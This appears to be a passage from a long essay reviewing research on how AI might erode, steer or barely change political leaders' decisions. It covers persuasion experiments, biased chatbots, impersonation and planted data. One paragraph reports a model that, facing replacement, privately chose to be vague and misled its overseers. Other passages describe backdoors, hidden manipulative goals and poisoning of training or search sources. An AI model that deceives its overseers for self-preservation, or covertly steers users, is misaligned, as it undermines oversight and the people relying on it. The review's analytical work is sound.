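Officials were cutting trade-offs out of ministers' papers long before AI. If a paper passes through four people, and each has an 80% chance of keeping a particular trade-off in, the trade-off will reach the minister only 41% of the time. If AI raised each person's chance to 90%, that figure would rise to 66%. Because human summaries are incomplete too, the incompleteness of AI summaries isn't enough to support the erosion view.

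A better argument is that when AI writes a summary, nobody may know what it left out. Senior officials and ministers normally question the official who wrote a recommendation, partly to bring out its trade-offs. An official who spent a week weighing the evidence can answer them, but one who spent an hour editing a chatbot's draft may not be able to. *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Institute for Government, a British think tank, warns that a draft can favour some political principles over others without saying so. An official who doesn't notice this will give the minister advice based on values the minister may not share.

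The transport minister's decision on driverless lorries shows how this could happen. An official asks a chatbot for the safest way to introduce them, and it suggests allowing them only at night, when the roads are emptier. The draft doesn't mention that night drivers would be the first to lose their jobs, because the question was about safety. A senior official shortens the paper, and an adviser adds a paragraph about timing. Every sentence in the final paper is true, but it still leaves out the job losses, and the minister, who promised at the last election to protect drivers' jobs, approves it.

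The Institute for Government also points out that models learn from written material, which leaves out much of what officials need to know. Hospital staff know which targets their managers are gaming, for example, but seldom publish it. Models also tend to give standard answers and may miss the latest work in a field, because less has been written about it and some of it appeared after their training. This missing material is often the most important in a period of rapid change.

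Despite these risks, the Institute for Government thinks the benefits are too large for the civil service to ignore. It compares checking an AI draft to checking a colleague's, and hopes officials will use the time they save to learn how hospitals and other services really work. The comparison is only partly right, because a colleague can usually explain why they left something out. The paper relies on argument and examples, so it can't show how often trade-offs disappear in this way. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving officials the same evidence, having half of them write a briefing with AI and half without, and asking them all what they left out.

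### When advisers agree because they used the same model

Leaders often treat agreement among their advisers as a sign that the advice is right. This is reasonable if the advisers reached their views separately. Suppose a leader follows the majority of five advisers, each of whom is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time.

If all five repeat the answer of one model that is right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 70% of the time. The benefit of having five advisers disappears before all of them use the model:

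| Advisers who repeat the model's answer | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None or one | 84% |
| Two | 78% |
| Three or more | 70% |

Relying on the same model distorts a leader's confidence even more than it reduces accuracy. Five independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time would all be right 17% of the time and all be wrong only 0.2% of the time, so their unanimous advice would be right almost 99% of the time. Five advisers who repeat one model always agree, but they are right only 70% of the time. A leader who didn't know they were using the same model could be almost 99% sure of advice that is wrong 30% of the time.

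If the model were right 85% of the time, however, five advisers who copied it would do slightly better than five who thought for themselves, although their agreement would still make the leader too confident. Human advisers aren't fully independent either, since many went to the same universities and read the same newspapers. The question is whether AI makes advisers' errors more alike than they already were.

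AlgorithmWatch and Guingrich and colleagues describe this risk but don't measure it. Okumura's results are some evidence that it is real. The four models came from three companies, yet nearly all their answers left out the same warning when the prompt asked for help with a recommendation. So five advisers using different chatbots could all have made the same mistake. But Okumura gave every model the same wording, and real advisers would word their questions differently, which might make their errors less alike.

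The tariffs that the Trump administration announced in April 2025 are the most prominent suspected case. The administration presented them as a response to unfair trade, but some high rates fell on very poor countries that buy few American goods. Observers worked out that the rate for many countries was calculated by dividing the American trade deficit in goods with that country by American imports from it, then halving the result. A country that sold the United States $100 million of goods and bought $40 million would face a 30% tariff. Several chatbots suggested this formula in answer to questions about how to fix trade deficits, with warnings that it was extremely simplistic and carried many risks.

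AlgorithmWatch, which uses the case to introduce its review, calls it "admittedly unprovable". The formula is simple enough for an official to think of without help, and chatbots learn from what people write, so the match could be a coincidence. The use of a chatbot also wouldn't explain why the president wanted tariffs. If staff did take the formula from a chatbot, checking it with another one would have seemed to confirm it, and the warnings were dropped at some point before the announcement.

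### Whether skills fade when AI does the work

The best-known recent evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals can measure doctors' performance by the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. The centres switched the software on or off depending on the date, so the researchers could see how doctors performed without it.

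The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without the software. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, and the mix of patients changed, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. The doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average, so they seem unlikely to have forgotten within a few months what an adenoma looks like. They may have been looking less carefully. An earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues found that people's eyes travelled less far over the image when AI was marking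 growths.

In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) objected that the fall could reflect "skill reallocation", in which people practise part of a job less once a tool does it reliably and pay more attention to the rest, as they did with calculators. They argued that this is dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

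A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' final rate was about the same as their initial rate.

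Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The trial included only six of them, so it could have missed a small decline.

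Other studies of colonoscopy also give some reassurance. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year Japanese study in which detection without AI did not decline, although the doctors may have been improving for other reasons. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI went on to do better on measures of quality. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such harms are.

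Evidence from other kinds of work is less direct. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI rated their own critical thinking lower. This doesn't show that AI caused the difference, because people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more. In *AI and Government Workers*, a Roosevelt Institute report on American state and local government, Shorey (2025) warns that AI can erode institutional knowledge and make decisions worse when mistakes go unchecked. The report's examples mostly involve frontline staff rather than people who advise ministers.

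The colonoscopy results apply only partly to policy work. The software marks a spot on a screen, but the doctor still does the whole examination. An official who asks a chatbot to summarise forty reports may not read any of them, so officials could lose more practice than the doctors did. They may also have no days without AI on which to make up the lost practice. A hospital can count the adenomas its doctors find, but a ministry has no similar number that would fall if its officials' judgement got worse.

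New officials may be at greater risk than experienced ones. The Institute for Government points out that junior officials have traditionally built their expertise by gathering evidence and turning it into recommendations, tasks that AI now does quickly. They will need expertise to check what AI produces, but they will have fewer chances to acquire it. The trainee doctors did well with AI, but they got their practice by performing colonoscopies themselves, and a junior official who only edits AI drafts doesn't get equivalent practice.

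Losing a skill does little harm if nobody will need it again, as with long division. The disagreement is partly about which skills leaders and officials will still need. An official probably doesn't need to be able to summarise forty reports by hand. But somebody has to notice when an AI summary answers the wrong question, and it is unclear whether people can learn to do that without writing many summaries themselves.

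A department would have to test officials without AI at regular intervals to find out whether their skills are fading. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose dividing the change in unaided performance by the time between tests. A negative result means people are getting worse. In their computer simulation, a person and an AI together outperformed the better of the two alone only when the researchers added a way for the person's skill to improve the joint result. Preventing skill loss was not enough. The simulation used no human data, but the point is plausible, because a minister's expertise won't improve a decision if the minister sees the briefing ten minutes before the deadline.

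### The fear of a general breakdown

Some writers fear that AI could damage a whole society's ability to work out what is true. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, imagines a century of discoveries arriving within a decade. It compares humanity to a medieval king who suddenly needs nuclear weapons while learning that people descend from apes. MacAskill and Moorhouse still expect AI to improve people's reasoning overall. *Thoughts on Epistemic Collapse*, a blog post written in reply, argues that this is far from certain. Fact-checking works only if people agree on what counts as evidence. Forecasting systems earn trust by building up a record, and people wouldn't have time for that. The post predicts that some people would believe everything AI told them, others would reject all of it, and most would go back and forth.

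The post's author has since become less sure of the details. In a note at the top, the author calls much of the language overly dramatic and expresses 30% confidence in the specific claims, but 70% in the broader claim that a severe breakdown would accompany an intelligence explosion. In March 2026 the author added that society could probably avoid a collapse if it adopted tools like those Forethought has sketched, and called that "a big if". Bengio and colleagues are more cautious, describing the idea that many individual losses of autonomy could add up to harm across society as "highly speculative" and saying that researchers lack methods to detect it.

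A reader of the post replied that people already defer to others on most questions, including whether the Earth orbits the Sun, and manage well. They can hold strange beliefs about the age of the Earth because little in their lives depends on it, but nearly everyone knows which side of the road to drive on. This is a good reason to doubt that everyone would become confused about everything, but it is less reassuring about leaders. A driver on the wrong side of the road finds out within seconds, while a minister who has misjudged a subsidy may be out of office before the results are in, and most of the harm will fall on other people.

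## The view that AI will let others steer leaders

People who hold the steering view think somebody will usually be trying to mislead a minister, whereas the harms in the erosion view can occur even if nobody is. Companies and foreign governments already spend heavily to influence ministers, because ministers grant licences, sign contracts and approve arms sales. If ministers and their staff do more of their reading and thinking with AI, anyone who can influence the AI may be able to influence their decisions.

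Forethought gives two reasons why AI could make it easier to steer leaders than in the past. Some people will have much better AI systems than others, and they could use that advantage to mislead everyone else. It may also be easier to change the behaviour of many AI systems at once than to persuade many people. A lorry manufacturer that wanted a whole transport department to think better of driverless lorries would once have had to lobby dozens of officials. If those officials all use the same chatbot, one change to it might be enough. Forethought adds that AI could skew leaders' views without anyone intending it. For example, a company might train a model partly to increase the company's profits, without noticing that this biased the model's answers.

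Some steering is manipulation, meaning influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning. But accurate arguments can also steer a minister, if someone with a hidden interest chose which ones the minister would hear.

### Who might steer leaders, and how

Some of those with the most to gain from steering leaders have little control over the AI that leaders use. Foreign states have intelligence services and can wait years for a result, but they seldom control the model that another country's ministry uses. Lobbyists have money and legal access to officials, but they seldom control the model either. The companies that supply the models decide how to train them, what standing instructions to give them and which requests they refuse. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, point out that suppliers could gain influence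 even if everyone had equal access to the best models, because they could decide which positions those models would argue for.

An AI system might also steer people towards aims of its own, if training had given it a goal its developers didn't intend. The evidence for this is much thinner. Bengio and colleagues reproduce an exchange in which researchers told Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, to defend its goal at all costs, then led it to believe they were about to replace it. When a user asked how a copy of the model had ended up on another server, it wrote in its private reasoning that it should be vague, then replied that it wasn't sure. This shows that a model could mislead its overseers, but the researchers had told this one to put its goal first.

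All these actors could use one or more of five routes:

- A chatbot argues for somebody's position in conversation with a minister or official.
- The AI system that an adviser uses every day favours one side in what it includes, leaves out or emphasises.
- Somebody fabricates a document or recording, or impersonates a person the minister trusts.
- AI writes letters or comments that seem to come from members of the public.
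- Somebody publishes false material where a model will learn from it during training, or find it when searching for an answer.

Suppliers are best placed to use the second route. Foreign states and lobbyists can use the others without anyone's permission.

### Persuasion in conversation

Researchers have studied direct persuasion more than any other route. In a set of experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 AI models, each instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no such conversation. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible raised agreement by 8.3 points, while those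 told to provide facts and evidence raised it by 10.6.

In experiments, talking to a model was between 41% and 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. So a minister who debates a policy with a chatbot is probably easier to steer than one who reads a short AI-written paper about it. The German digital minister's sessions of four or five rounds were not much shorter than the experiments' average of seven, although the chatbots in the experiments were trying to change participants' minds.

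In these experiments, giving the model information about the participant increased persuasion by only 0.4 points on average, although many people fear that AI will persuade leaders by exploiting what it knows about them. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages weren't clearly more persuasive than generic ones. It found no clear benefit from interaction either, which conflicts with the larger study. But the personal information was fairly basic, such as age, party and a short explanation of the person's view. A chatbot that had read two years of a minister's email would know much more, and these results are weak evidence of how persuasive it would be.

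The number of factual claims mattered much more. The settings that made models more persuasive generally also made them produce more checkable claims, but those claims were less accurate. When one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, because telling a model to make things up didn't help it persuade people. They were probably a by-product of producing so many claims, but a minister could still end up repeating them in parliament.

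The experiments also weaken Forethought's argument about unequal access. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small model that anyone can download and added software that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This raised the model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o from the previous summer. A lobbying firm or a poor country could therefore build a model this persuasive without a frontier company's help, though it would still have to get a minister to talk to the model.

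Talking to an AI model can also shift voters' choice of candidate, which people might be expected to hold more firmly than a view on one policy. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The effects were larger than researchers typically find for video advertisements, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would be the same in a real campaign, as Nature Asia (2025) notes. Such a warning might make people more resistant, and an official using a biased chatbot would not get one.

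This evidence doesn't show that AI persuades better than the people ministers already hear from. The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, with 6,923 participants, compared AI with elite debaters and professional canvassers. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, helped choose the topics, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing and earned more if they did well against the AI. They raised agreement by 8.3 points, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. The canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, raised it by 6.9 points. Coaching and practice against the AI narrowed the gap between the debaters and the AI but didn't close it.

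Speed and length seem to explain most of the AI's advantage. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. A two-page limit on briefing papers therefore helps protect ministers, because it removes much of what made the AI persuasive. It gives less protection to an official who spends an hour with a chatbot, without any such limit, before writing the paper.

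Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Most of the persuasive effect wore off, though. Five to ten months later, 2,782 of the participants rated the issues again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

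### A tilt in the model that advisers use

Officials usually ask a chatbot to explain a subject, comment on a plan or draft text, and a biased model could influence them while doing any of these, even if they don't ask it to argue with them.

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to a leader's job. In it, 299 American Democrats and Republicans acted as mayor and divided a city's remaining budget between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Each participant proposed a budget, got feedback from a chatbot, discussed it and then made a final decision. The chatbot was liberal, conservative or neutral, and participants didn't know that it might be biased.

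On average, Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5 points. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0 points. The researchers produced the bias just by adding instructions to GPT-3.5, an old and fairly weak model, and participants sent an average of five messages.

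The biased chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different topics, with the conservative one, for example, talking more about safety and security. About 54% of the participants who had a biased chatbot noticed the bias, and the researchers found no sign that noticing reduced its influence. The study was too small to rule out a modest reduction, and people who notice bias may differ in other ways from those who don't. Still, officials probably shouldn't assume that knowing about a chatbot's bias makes it safe to use.

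A biased AI system can also change people's beliefs while helping them write. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about social media with suggestions from such a system. Their beliefs moved by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30% of them detected the bias. In another experiment that Bengio and colleagues list, 108 people did realistic tasks involving 40,000 words of documents, with a financial reward for doing well. AI assistance designed to cause mistakes raised their error rate by 40 percentage points in half an hour. That experiment was small, but its tasks were much closer to an official's work than a chat about politics is.

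A supplier or intruder might not need to tell the model to deceive anyone. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some then talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive people. A comparison group read cards that also favoured one option.

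The table shows how many of the people who began on the opposite side ended up switching, calculated from the published results.

| Topic | One-sided cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, about 30% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers had asked for such tactics, and about 9% did when they hadn't. The two versions changed people's minds about equally often, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief. The hidden goal seems to have mattered more than the manipulative tactics. A department that tested a model only for threats, flattery or lies could therefore approve one that still steered its staff.

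Steering may not explain all of the difference between the chatbot and the cards, because people could ask the chatbot questions, which may have helped them understand the investment. The results also varied by country, and the AI with only a hidden goal did no better than the cards on health.

A model may be able to change what people think of a policy without discussing it. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) set up one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules, which forbid some actions whatever good they might do, and another to judge actions by their consequences. In their first experiment, 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of the two. Each group's moral judgements moved towards its model's approach. Immediately afterwards, the rule-based model's users scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on rule-based thinking than the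 other group, and two weeks later the gap was still 0.53.

In a second experiment, 274 Americans either discussed the dilemmas with one of the models or considered them alone. They then rated 11 proposed policies that the models had not been told to discuss, including mandatory vaccination, abortion rights and tougher interrogation of terrorists. The rule-based model made people think in a more rule-based way, and people who thought that way were less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies. The consequence-based model had no such indirect effect, perhaps because people who care about consequences can disagree about what the consequences will be.

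Lyu and colleagues think that rule-based thinking makes people wary of actively causing harm, and so more inclined to leave things as they are. If so, a supplier that gave its model strict moral rules for good reasons could make officials more cautious about every new policy. That caution could do harm in a period of rapid change, when doing nothing may be more dangerous than acting. But the link between moral outlook and votes is partly a correlation. The researchers randomly assigned people to models but could not randomly assign how rule-based their thinking was, so other differences between people could explain some of their views on policy.

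Any supplier's model will have some tilt, because developers have to decide how it should answer contested questions. Flip tests can reveal some of it, but a deliberate tilt could be harder to find. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could tamper with a model during its development to give it a hidden objective or a backdoor (behaviour that appears only under certain conditions). If a model favoured one manufacturer only when a question mentioned motorway licences, hundreds of tests on other subjects would miss it. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but nobody has established whether tampering would work in practice, and some experts think good security would prevent it.

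### Forged officials, invented constituents and planted facts

Among the ways AI could let others steer leaders, impersonation has the clearest record of reaching senior officials. In May 2025 the FBI warned that people had been posing as senior American officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of their targets were current or former officials. That summer the State Department warned its diplomats that someone had used AI to imitate Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. The impostor had contacted at least three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress.

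The Rubio impersonations apparently failed, and the FBI described a scheme to get into people's accounts, not to change policy. So these cases show that impostors can reach people at the top of government, but not that they can change a decision. A false message would be most dangerous when there is little time to check it. A foreign minister who gets an odd request about next month's summit can ring the embassy, but may feel unable to wait if a familiar voice says that missiles will launch in ten minutes.

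Some experimental evidence suggests that written forgeries can persuade people. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of 8,221 people in which AI-written propaganda raised agreement by 21 percentage points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda. AI was about as persuasive as the professionals, and it is much cheaper. The effect of the real propaganda also shows that states could persuade people before they had AI.

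Faking public support used to take either many people or many identical letters, and staff could easily spot the letters. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether AI had removed that obstacle. In 2020 they sent more than 30,000 emails about six political issues to roughly 7,000 American state legislators. GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, wrote some of the emails and students wrote the rest. Legislators' offices answered the AI-written emails less often, but the difference was under two percentage points.

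This is one of the few experiments to involve real politicians' offices. It measured replies, though, and an aide can send a polite reply without the legislator changing a vote or even seeing the letter. The greater danger is probably that AI-written mail could distort an office's count of letters for and against a policy. If an office counts 400 letters against driverless lorries and 50 in favour, the legislator may take that as a rough measure of local opinion, even if one person with a chatbot produced 380 of them. AI has improved a lot since GPT-3, so staff would now find it even harder to tell AI-written letters from human ones.

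Someone could also steer leaders by planting false material in the sources their AI systems use. Some chatbots search the web or a department's own files when they answer a question, so a false page could affect an answer the day after someone publishes it. Material that enters a model's training data takes longer to have an effect and is harder to remove. Forethought points out that whoever planted the material could be misled too, if their own AI systems learned from the same sources.

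Planting false claims should be easiest on subjects that few people have written about. A false claim about last week's failure of a new type of lorry sensor might compete with three news articles, rather than the thousands of books on the causes of the First World War. In a period of rapid change, leaders face more questions about such new subjects and have the most reason to ask a chatbot. Forethought describes a subtler version, in which someone leaves the important facts available but surrounds them with technicalities and many readable, distracting reports.

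### Whether steering would work on a leader

Sceptics can accept all these experiments and still doubt that AI will give anyone much new power over leaders. Ministers know that lobbyists and spies have tried to mislead them for centuries. They have firm views, experienced staff and opponents who point out their mistakes. Bengio and colleagues found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread in the real world, or that it works better than what people produce. AI companies that investigated influence operations on their systems found little sign that many people had shared the content. Getting content in front of people often costs more than writing it, and people who hear several competing views are harder to persuade.

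These are strong reasons to doubt that AI will soon transform mass propaganda, but they are weaker when applied to a minister. Reaching the audience is the hard part for a propagandist, and a minister who uses a chatbot is already reading its answers. A lobbyist has to ask for a meeting, and in many countries has to declare it. The minister also knows whom the lobbyist works for and can discount the advice accordingly, but has no similar reason to discount what a chatbot says when asked for background.

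The fact that persuasion fades also protects voters more than leaders. An effect that shrinks from 12.9 points to 1.9 over several months may be gone by election day. But a minister who talks to a chatbot on Tuesday might sign the licence on Thursday, and the lorries will still be on the road after the minister's opinion has drifted back. The opinions of someone who uses a biased model every week may never drift back, though none of these experiments ran long enough to test that.

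Knowing about an issue helps people resist AI persuasion, but perhaps not very much. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. A health minister with 20 years in medicine would know far more than either group. But ministers are likely to rely on AI most for subjects they don't know, where they may have no firm view to defend.

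The small number of decision-makers matters most of all. If 60% of voters oppose driverless lorries and a chatbot steered in the manufacturer's favour changes the minds of 5% of those opponents, opposition falls to 57%, still a majority. But suppose a committee of five ministers is split three to two against the lorries, and the chatbot has a 5% chance of changing each opponent's mind. Only one of the three has to switch to reverse the decision, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of the people who began by opposing a position supported it after talking to the AI. Ministers are surely harder to persuade, but even if they were a tenth as likely to switch, the manufacturer would still have about a 14% chance of getting its way.

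The calculation assumes that the ministers decide separately and that nobody pushes the other way. But rival manufacturers and drivers' unions would push the other way, and a good official might catch the problem before the meeting. To catch it, the official would need a source that doesn't rely on the same model or the same planted report.

Apart from the letters to legislators, these experiments tested ordinary people, most of them paid to take part online. Ministers have more at stake and better-informed critics, which should make them harder to steer. They are also busier. The typical participant in the 2026 experiments on political attitudes spent 14 minutes discussing a single policy, longer than many ministers can spend on one of the papers they are given to read each evening.

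## The view that AI will change little because knowledge is not what limits leaders

Some people expect AI to change leaders' decisions little because they think leaders usually know enough to choose well. In their view, what leaders do depends mostly on elections, coalition partners, the law, personal loyalties and whether their staff can carry a decision out. They doubt that better advice, weaker skills or hidden influence would matter much, because each would work by changing what a minister believes about the facts.

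A transport minister could be certain that driverless lorries are safe and still refuse to license them. A coalition partner might threaten to leave the government, an old law might require a human driver, or the licensing agency might have no inspectors who understand the software. A better briefing wouldn't remove any of these obstacles.

Suppose the minister cares only about seats in parliament. Licensing the lorries would lose the party six seats in towns that depend on haulage, and a good safety record would win it four elsewhere. The party loses two seats even if the lorries are certain to be safe, so no safety forecast can change the decision. If a good record would win eight seats instead, licensing gains seats on average whenever the chance of a good record is above 75%, and raising the forecast from 60% to 90% would change the decision. The limited-effect view therefore depends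 on how often the facts could change a leader's decision.

### How politicians read evidence they dislike

Leaders can also fail to learn from the evidence they have because of motivated reasoning, which means interpreting information in a way that supports a conclusion they already favour. If politicians do this a lot, an AI system could give them excellent evidence and their beliefs would still change little.

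In November 2014, researchers invited all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors to take a survey, and 954 did. Some of them saw a made-up table showing how many parents were satisfied with each of two schools, and had to say which school did better. One school always satisfied 84% of parents and the other 75%, but the table gave only counts, so councillors had to do some arithmetic. (A school with 168 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied ones does better than a school with 300 and 100, although it has fewer satisfied parents.)

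When the researchers called the schools A and B, about three-quarters of councillors chose correctly, and their politics made no clear difference. Other councillors saw the same numbers with one school labelled public and the other private. In this experiment and a similar one about road maintenance, an estimated 84% to 98% of councillors got the right answer when it suited their views on privatisation. Among those whose views clashed with it most, only 38% to 61% did, and the low end of that range is worse than chance.

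Giving councillors more evidence didn't reduce the effect of their preferences. In a third experiment, they compared a public and a private provider of rehabilitation after injuries, using one, three or five sets of figures that all favoured the same provider. When the private provider did better, the gap in accuracy between the councillors who most liked that result and those who most disliked it grew from 28 percentage points with one set to 50 with five. Those who liked the result read it more accurately as the evidence grew, while the others hardly changed. The gap also widened when the public provider did better, but that increase could have been due to chance.

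Christensen and Moynihan, who ran similar experiments with Danish councillors on care for older people, think that politicians who misjudge information will probably misuse it too. City councils account for about half of public spending in Denmark, so such mistakes could be expensive. But the data in these experiments were fictitious and the answers had no consequences. Some councillors may have answered to express their opinion of privatisation, and might read a real table more carefully before signing a contract.

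The results are evidence against the idea that AI will improve decisions just by supplying more evidence. A chatbot that found a minister five studies instead of one might mostly help ministers who already agreed with the findings. But AI could also do the arithmetic, and a councillor who reads "84% against 75%" has much less room for error than one who has to work out the percentages from four numbers. The councillor could still decide that parents' satisfaction is the wrong way to judge a school, which is sometimes a fair objection but can also be an excuse to ignore the figures.

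### Whether evidence changes policy

If a lack of knowledge were the main obstacle, governments would usually adopt a policy after their own trial showed that it worked. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) checked whether American cities did this. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 cities ran 73 randomised trials with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that helps governments test small changes to their letters and emails. One trial tested a simpler letter asking people to pay overdue traffic fines.

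These changes should have been unusually easy to adopt. They were cheap, the cities had tested them on their own residents, and officials had dealt with legal and political objections before the trials began. Yet the cities adopted only 20 of the 73 (27%). They adopted 30% of the changes that had a statistically significant benefit and 25% of the rest.

Whether the city already sent the letter mattered much more. Cities adopted 67% of changes to messages they had been sending before the trial, but only 12% of messages they had created for it. The published percentages imply the following counts:

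| Type of message | Adopted after a clear benefit | Adopted without a clear benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Already in use before the trial | 9 of 10 | 5 of 11 |
| New for the trial | 1 of 23 | 5 of 29 |

So cities used the evidence when they were going to send a letter anyway and only had to choose the wording, but they almost never adopted even a clearly successful message when sending it would have meant extra work. Cost doesn't seem to explain this, because the gap was about as large for emails and other online messages, which cost almost nothing to send. DellaVigna and colleagues mainly blame organisational inertia. Researchers, government workers and others who predicted the results expected existing messages to have an advantage of only 11 percentage points, a fifth of the real one.

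In 15 cases, staff said years later that they still remembered the result of their trial, and in 14 of them they were right, so the officials had not simply forgotten what they learned. DellaVigna and colleagues asked city officials what would help them adopt a successful message. Officials put priority from senior decision-makers first, followed by practical support, training, staff time and money. They rated stronger evidence and reminders least helpful. The researchers estimate that the cities got only a third of the improvement they would have had from adopting everything that worked.

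An experiment in Brazil seems to be evidence against this view. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues studied 1,818 mayors at a national convention in late 2016. They invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of the invited mayors came. The researchers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later to ask whether they sent reminders.

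About 32% of municipalities in the comparison group sent tax reminders. Attending the session raised the chance by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the true effect could be anywhere from about zero to 21 points. Tax officials in the invited mayors' municipalities also had more accurate beliefs about how well reminders work, which suggests that the information had spread. But Hjort and colleagues can't rule out that a plain recommendation, with no research behind it, would have worked as well.

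In a separate experiment, Brazilian officials, most of them mayors, received the results of studies on programmes for young children. On average, they moved their estimates towards the findings and showed no sign of favouring results that confirmed what they already thought, although about a quarter didn't change their estimates at all. The results may differ from those in Denmark because privatisation divides Danish parties, whereas a mayor can accept that a nursery programme works less well than expected without giving up a political position.

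The American and Brazilian results can be reconciled by differences between the two settings. The Brazilian researchers spoke directly to mayors, who wanted more tax revenue and had the power to make reminder letters a priority. The letters were cheap and uncontroversial. In the American cities, staff already had the evidence but often had no routine for using it and no instruction from above to create one. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and found signs that the session was more persuasive where a municipality already sent letters, but the estimate was imprecise and another explanation also fitted the data.

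Together, the two studies suggest that information changes policy when a leader lacks it, wants what it offers and can easily act on it. Suppose leaders want half of all useful reforms and have the staff to carry out 40% of them, and that wanting a reform, having the staff for it and knowing about it are independent. Even leaders who knew about every useful reform would then adopt only 20% of them. If leaders now know about half, they adopt 10%, and an AI system that told them about the rest would double that. If they already know about 90%, the same system would raise adoption only from 18% to 20%.

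This arithmetic assumes that AI only supplies knowledge. AI could also provide some of the practical support that American officials asked for, by drafting a new letter, working out who should get it and sending it every month. That might do more than further research to get cities using the 22 successful new messages they dropped, though it wouldn't make a mayor care about them.

### Why governments may take up AI slowly

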